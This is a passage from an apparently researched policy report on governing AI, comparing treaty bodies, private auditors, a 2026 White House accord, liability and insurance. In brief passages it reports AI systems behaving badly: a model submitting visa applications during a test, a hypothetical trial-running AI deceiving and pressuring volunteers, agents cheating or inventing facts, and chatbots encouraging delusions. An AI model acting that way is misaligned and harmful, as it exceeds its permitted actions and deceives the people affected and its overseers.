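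Chesterman and Hall wrote that the world shouldn't wait for a crisis. Three months later, in October, Chesterman argued that major changes to global institutions have required one. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two positions are compatible if a weak agency can become a strong one when a crisis comes. The IAEA opened with American support in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

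A coalition formed now could use the time before a crisis to train inspectors and find out which tests work on open-weight models. It could then offer that expertise if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing, although frightened governments might still prefer to set up a body of their own.

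## How well have existing international supervisors worked?

A coalition that trained AI inspectors would be using methods that other international bodies have used for decades, some with great success. But according to the largest study of whether treaties work, most have no measurable effect.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year review of research on treaties, which he and his colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The studies covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. When the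 team combined the 82 better studies, only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

In the other five fields, negotiators could improve a treaty's chances only by adding enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This weakens the case for an AI body that inspects and publishes but can't punish. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties work less well when more countries negotiate them, which favours starting with a small group.

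Trade treaties may do better because each side can retaliate. If a country breaks its promise on tariffs, the exporting country it harms can bring a claim and eventually raise its own tariffs. By contrast, a government that mistreats its own citizens does little direct harm to other members of a human rights treaty. Every member of a disarmament treaty has an interest in every other member's compliance, and *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives this as the reason such treaties need independent inspectors. An agreement to limit dangerous training runs would resemble disarmament, while jurisdictional certification, which threatens to close markets, would be closer to trade.

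It is hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. Suppose 50 countries sign a ban on a pesticide and 45 obey it. If 40 of those 45 had already stopped using it, the treaty changed the behaviour of five at most. A treaty can also look like a failure even when it helped, because governments often negotiate when a problem is getting worse.

Treaties against rare disasters are the hardest to judge. If a treaty halved the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 50 years would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but avoiding war would be the most likely outcome with or without the treaty. A treaty can therefore do a great deal of good without producing evidence that Hoffman's team could count.

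### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its compliance. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30, it should have 120 left. If inspectors find 112, the missing 8 kilograms are about what the agency considers enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. But measurement is imprecise. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

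President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for peaceful countries being more willing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concluded that the treaty had made members less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. So at least one security treaty seems to have done better than Hoffman's average.

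Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it all in place, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the site they were inspecting. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give them much wider access. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that even then they relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

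The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it have to declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can demand to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had it in force in 2024. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. It needs a lot of evidence before it will rule out secret activities, so the others weren't necessarily cheating.

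Inspections in North Korea exposed a false declaration but did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a further inspection, left the NPT in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. It expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009, so the IAEA now has to monitor it by satellite. Years of UN sanctions have not stopped its nuclear program. A new building at its Yongbyon complex could hold up to 28 groups of centrifuges, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the country has since extended an older plant there.

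Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program and close inspection in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually cut back the inspectors' access and enriched more uranium. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped its checks in Iran when the attacks began. It had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

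Nobody outside Iran has been able to account for that uranium since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites and that their only recent inspections were at an undamaged power station. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing wrecked or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the most dangerous material. Anyone who proposes force as the last resort in an AI treaty should expect the same problem.

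Most countries comply with nuclear nonproliferation rules because they want nuclear energy or feel safe enough without a bomb. Many also depend on the United States. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because the countries most afraid of them give up before anyone imposes them. The countries that end up sanctioned are those like North Korea, which had little American trade or aid to lose. A threat to withhold AI chips could deter most countries in the same way.

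### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Since 1999 it has audited governments, not airlines, to check whether each country has a proper aviation law, employs enough qualified inspectors and investigates accidents. ICAO publishes the audit results, including warnings of serious safety concerns, but it can't ground an airline.

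When ICAO finds that a country supervises its airlines poorly, other governments impose the penalty. In 2015 ICAO found that Thailand had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourists, set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

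Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that airline passengers' risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. ICAO deserves some of the credit, but so do better engines, better training and national regulators, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Airlines also have an unusually strong interest in safety, because a crash destroys their own aircraft, kills their own staff and scares away customers. Harm from an AI model is more likely to fall on people outside the company that developed it.

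ICAO's audits assess a country's oversight system in general, so they were never likely to find the software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and other countries largely accepted the American certificate. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Jurisdictional certification of AI would have the same weakness if countries trusted an American approval of a dangerous model. It helped that other regulators could still act alone, as China did after the second crash when it grounded the plane two days before the United States.

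Aviation investigators learn from each crash and near miss, and pilots can report their own mistakes. AI also has many incidents to learn from, including the Medicare breach, but aviation's system works only because people report incidents promptly.

### The Basel Committee

Central bankers from the main industrial economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank left foreign banks unpaid. The committee has no treaty and no legal power, so its standards take effect only when its members write them into national rules.

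The Basel Committee's members first agreed on a common capital standard in 1988, partly because of pressure from the United States and Britain. Those two countries had reached their own agreement in January 1987 and could have imposed it on foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held less capital, soon agreed to a joint standard because its banks could hardly give up the world's two main financial centres. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would find hard to ignore.

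A revision in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. If a bank estimated that $100 billion of mortgages carried less than a third of the risk assigned under the old rules, it might need $1.2 billion of capital for them instead of $4 billion. In the summer of 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own models. It decided it had capital to spare and announced a higher dividend, less than two months before its customers queued to take their money out.

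After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, including a buffer. It also required capital of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total assets, regardless of the risk estimated by the bank's own models. A bank with $100 billion of mortgages would therefore need at least $3 billion of capital against them. AI regulators face a similar choice between letting developers assess their own models and setting a cruder limit, such as one on computing power, that is harder to manipulate.

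Large banks' capital ratios nearly doubled in the decade after 2011, a success for a committee with no power to punish. It can only send reviewers from other member countries and publish a grade. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU kept some of the exceptions they had criticised. American officials loosened several rules for medium-sized banks in 2019, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023. Credit Suisse had to be rescued later that month, days after Swiss officials had confirmed that it met its capital and liquidity requirements.

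Bankers and governments at least agree on what a failed bank looks like, and they see enough failures to revise their rules. Nobody knows how much safety testing an AI developer would have to do to match the protection a bank gets from holding 7 per cent capital.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 without a treaty, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries assess each country's laws and how well it applies them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix them, and a few, including Iran and North Korea, are on a blacklist.

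When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey-lists a country, the country pays no fine, but foreign banks become wary of its customers. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Governments usually respond, and all 23 countries on an earlier blacklist had done enough to leave it by 2006. By FATF's own count, the share of countries that had satisfactorily adopted its standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

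It is much less clear that criminals launder less money. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) that the whole system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. That figure relies on very rough estimates of how much criminals earn, but even a result ten times better would be poor. Countries can far more easily pass a law to get off a list than catch launderers. A similar list for AI might produce many new laws without making models safer.

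The lists don't affect every country equally, because banks can stop dealing with Barbados much more easily than they can stop dealing in dollars. Barbados spent four years on the grey list before leaving it in 2024. The United States has never been on the list, although FATF's reviewers faulted it in 2016 for letting people hide behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025.

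*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed FATF's peer reviews as a model for AI. Chip makers and cloud companies could take the role banks have now, refusing customers in countries on the list. This would put a lot of pressure on a country that rents its computing power from abroad, but little on one that runs open-weight models on its own chips.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

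In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already called for binding global rules through The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose record is some of the best evidence for their view. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But UN-backed investigators concluded that Syria used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, three years after shipping out its declared stockpile. As in Iraq, the inspectors could check only what the government had declared.

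The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, considers global control of AI unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will limit its own AI work while its adversaries continue theirs. It accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, partly because the most advanced projects may be secret and the technology has so many users.

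*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics of an "IAEA for AI" mainly object that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree on the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that a trained model may be intangible, but training one takes vast amounts of equipment and electricity. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. He also expects tests of frontier models to produce evidence that governments could agree on.

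Belfield is right about training, and chips may even be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. But the comparison fails once a model exists, because a thief can copy it in hours and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Nuclear inspectors can also use enrichment levels to help distinguish civilian from military uses, since most power stations run on uranium far too weakly enriched for a bomb, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI agency that didn't address such differences would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

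In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, at least partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. According to one work in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China could have the same suspicion of an American-led AI body, particularly one that froze countries' current ranking in AI. But nobody can say whether a fairer plan would have succeeded in 1946.

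The table compares the conditions that helped these supervisors with the situation in AI.

| Condition | Where it helped | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce physical input | Nuclear safeguards | Largely, for training frontier models; hardly at all for copied models or research |
| A clear measure of compliance | Nuclear safeguards and bank capital | Partly: inspectors can measure computing power much better than safety |
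| A shared interest in safety | Aviation and banking | Partly: every state fears a catastrophe, but some fear losing the race more |
| A market that can exclude outsiders | Aviation, banking and the FATF lists | Largely, for chips and cloud services; poorly, for open-weight models and internal use |
| A reward for joining | Access to civilian nuclear technology | Possible through access to chips and models, but no supervisor offers it yet |
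| Frequent failures to learn from | Aviation and banking | Yes, for small incidents; no, for catastrophes |
| Power over the strongest members | Weak in all four cases | Weak, because the United States and China control most of the chips and models |

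## Can courts, insurers and private auditors do part of the work?

The United States could severely weaken most international supervisors by not joining them, and its government would rather have AI companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council session, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety checks. The accord relies partly on outside auditors. Several stricter proposals also rely partly on auditors, but would back them with licences, lawsuits or insurance.

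### The White House accord

The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign.

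Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four steps that each company should take:

- Monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
- Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
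- Have an independent committee of the board receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but the law specifies what those accounts must contain. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*), so a company whose controls were designed to do very little could pass.

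Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A public promise has some force, since breaking it would be embarrassing. But the accord sets no penalties, and a company that ignored it would not automatically break any law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises, as it has often done over privacy policies. It might try the same here, though it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such vague promises. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*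 (2026).

In early October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, but its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

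The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each company has until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

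The accord also doesn't say who may be an auditor or what counts as independent. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. For example, an auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but the objection is sound.

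### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to put private auditors under public control in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required result but leave open how to achieve it. For AI systems that prescribe medicine, it might allow no more than one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions.

Private firms would then apply for licences to act as regulators. To get one, a firm would have to convince the government that its methods could achieve the result. One applicant might test each system on thousands of invented patients, while another might monitor real prescriptions and stop the system when errors rose.

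Every developer of such a system would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulator would inspect its clients and write the detailed rules they had to follow. The government would audit the regulators. If a regulator's clients kept exceeding the error limit, the government could suspend or withdraw the regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve regulation. A regulator that kept errors down with fewer delays would win clients, so it would have a reason to invest in better tests. It could also pay enough to recruit people who would otherwise work for a developer, which few governments can do.

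### When developers choose the most lenient auditor

The same competition could also ruin the scheme. Suppose a model has a fault that a strict auditor would find and a lenient one would miss, and that fixing it would take three months and cost $300 million in lost sales. A developer that cared only about money would pay the lenient auditor far more than the strict one charges, and strict auditors would lose clients until they relaxed their standards.

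In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution.

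The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence that auditors' incentives matter. It is also a warning for regulatory markets, because the reform that worked stopped factories from choosing their auditors, while Hadfield and Clark would let companies choose theirs.

Licensing is meant to deter lenient audits by putting the auditor's future profits at risk. Suppose an auditor can earn an extra $5 million by passing a faulty model, but will lose a licence worth $100 million in future profits if caught. If the government re-examines one audit in ten and always recognises a bad one, the auditor's expected loss from cheating is $10 million, which is more than it gains. If the government re-examines one in fifty, the expected loss is only $2 million, so cheating is profitable.

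Private regulation works only if the government can recognise a bad audit. The government can count prescription errors, but if the goal is to stop models from helping anyone cause an epidemic, every auditor will have a perfect record until the first disaster. The government would therefore have to judge the auditors' methods itself, which requires the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

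The threat to withdraw an auditor's licence also has to be believable. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, only four firms could still audit the largest companies, and governments have been wary of losing another. Frontier developers are so few that they might support only two or three specialist auditors.

Europe's experience with medical devices shows that licensing is hard to get right. Manufacturers there choose among private certifiers that national governments have approved. In *How a Fake Hip Showed Up Failings in European Device Regulation* (2012), Deborah Cohen described how undercover reporters found certifiers willing to approve an invented hip implant modelled on ones that had failed. The EU tightened its rules for certifiers in 2017, but afterwards too few approved certifiers were available for the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed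 deadlines for many existing devices to as late as 2028. The AI Act relies on the same kind of private certifier for some high-risk systems.

Paying auditors for each violation they find can backfire. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2024). If companies behave well whenever they expect a good audit, good auditors find nothing and earn nothing, so they stop investing in better methods. The researchers recommend rewarding auditors for improving their ability to detect problems, even when they don't find any.

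### Laws and bills on independent verifiers

The main federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees in July. It would create a licensing system for auditors and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could change. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says that large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" for ongoing assessments. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and oversee the verifiers.

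The bill therefore includes a legal duty and a licence, which the White House accord lacks, whereas the draft that Anthropic circulated would have let evaluators certify themselves. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how often the Commerce Department rechecks the verifiers' work.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

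Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a Democratic alternative that would give the federal government a role in testing. Government testing would avoid the question of who pays the auditor, but the government would have to hire testers.

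In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory, independent audits. They also want the government to set the safety standards and states to keep the right to add stricter rules.

Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models. It allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

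The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have let developers use a certificate from a private certifier as a defence if someone sued them over an injury. Such a defence would encourage developers to get certified, but it would also make a lenient certifier much more valuable to them, because a certificate would protect them in court as well as reassure customers.

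### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an auditor that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It has said it accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models, though companies have given it free access and computing credits. It also learns a good deal from talking to the developers' staff.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and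 replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, since a leak could help thieves or competitors, and it can't let each employee decide what to send out. But if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator, they will say less, whatever OpenAI intended.

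SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators. A law that requires audits could fill this gap by letting licensed auditors interview staff in private and making it illegal to punish employees for answering. It would also have to penalize auditors who reveal the developer's secrets.

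### Making companies pay for near misses

Audits are meant to find faults before they do harm, and liability gives developers a reason to look for faults themselves. But liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an accident does modest harm but shows that the company had risked something far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk.

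In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, but a system that does this might have done much more damage if it had been more capable or had been given another task.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident costing $10 million, and a 0.01 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion more than the developer could pay. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, which no court could collect afterwards. If the smaller accident happened, the court would therefore award $1 billion in damages on top of the $10 million. Before release, the developer would expect to pay 10 per cent of $1.01 billion, or $101 million, equal to the expected harm from both risks. A company worth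 $200 billion could pay the $1 billion, so the threat of these damages would be credible.

American courts couldn't simply adopt this formula. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times that compensation. Congress might do better to collect the money as a fine or a tax.

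A court would also have to estimate the 0.01 per cent. If it chose 0.1 per cent instead, the developer would owe $10 billion. Regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to block a model, but a developer that has overpaid can still sell its product. The scheme also fails if no accident precedes the disaster.

Weil's proposal could make companies more secretive, since admitting to a near miss might cost them $1 billion. OpenAI was already slow to report the Medicare breach, so this would be a serious drawback. A court could reduce the damages against a company that reported an accident promptly and increase them for one that hid it.

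### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

American states are now testing how well ordinary liability works. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

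In these suits, a state can act on behalf of everyone affected, which addresses one of Shavell's objections to liability, that victims may not sue. The state can also demand internal documents, which may reveal more than a voluntary audit would.

Proving the cause will be harder. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI can argue that a person might have died without using ChatGPT. Deception may be easier to prove, because a state could compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company's own tests showed. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as a product or as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

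A victory for the states would give every chatbot company a reason to improve its protections for children. It would be much less informative about catastrophic risks, because OpenAI can probably afford whatever these courts are likely to award.

### What insurers will cover

A developer that has to buy insurance pays for a risk before anything goes wrong. If the insurer charges less for a well-tested model, the developer has a financial reason to test. But many insurers would rather not cover AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

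Specialist insurers have started to offer cover for AI risks. In 2025, Armilla began using the Lloyd's market in London to sell policies that pay out when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests AI agents against its own standard and offers cover of up to $50 million. Desai reports that AIUC's certification, which involves retesting every quarter, is now offered alongside a common type of security audit. These policies mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI agents. Among frontier developers, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 report in the *Financial Times*, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

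Insurers are wary because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. If all the hospitals use the same AI model and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion. The average payout is $100 million in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion payout.

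Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve the problem of catastrophes either. If the firm in the earlier trillion-dollar example, with its 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, had a $10 billion policy, the insurer would expect to pay $10 million, so the premium would reflect only a hundredth of the risk.

American nuclear insurance offers a partial remedy. The law requires the owner of each large reactor to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own. Every owner therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to contribute up to $20 billion each after an AI disaster, they would have a strong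 financial reason to police each other, as Trump expects. The $120 billion they could raise would still fall far short of $1 trillion.

### Which tool for which harm?

The table matches some harms from AI to those best placed to deal with them.

| Harm | Who could deal with it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent cheats at its work or invents facts | Buyers | Published test results and an easy way to switch |
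| A chatbot or agent injures someone or damages a business | Courts | Evidence of the cause, and insurance if the developer is small |
| An AI system makes errors that its users can't see, as in prescribing | National regulators, with licensed auditors | A measurable limit on errors and regular rechecks of the auditors |
| A model could help someone cause a catastrophe | National regulators | Their own testers and the power to stop a release |
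| A rival state secretly trains a dangerous model | An international check | Access to chips, data centres and records |

Some cases need more than one of these checks. The Medicare breach did little damage, so a lawsuit might not be worth its cost, and OpenAI's customers had no reason to leave. An American regulator could have required OpenAI to monitor its internal agents more closely and to warn Australia quickly. Australia would need an international check only if it couldn't rely on the American regulator to enforce those rules.

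Open-weight models are harder for courts and regulators to control. A court can order a developer to pay for the harm its published model does, but the person who removed the safeguards may be untraceable or have no money. A regulator can stop a release only in its own country. Any check on the most dangerous open-weight models would have to happen before publication, and at least the United States and China would have to agree to it.

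Private auditors are least useful between the United States and China. China would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by OpenAI, even one with an American licence, and the United States would have little reason to trust one in Shanghai. But if both countries licensed their auditors, inspectors from an international body could examine how each government supervises them, including how often it rechecks their work and whether it has ever withdrawn a licence.
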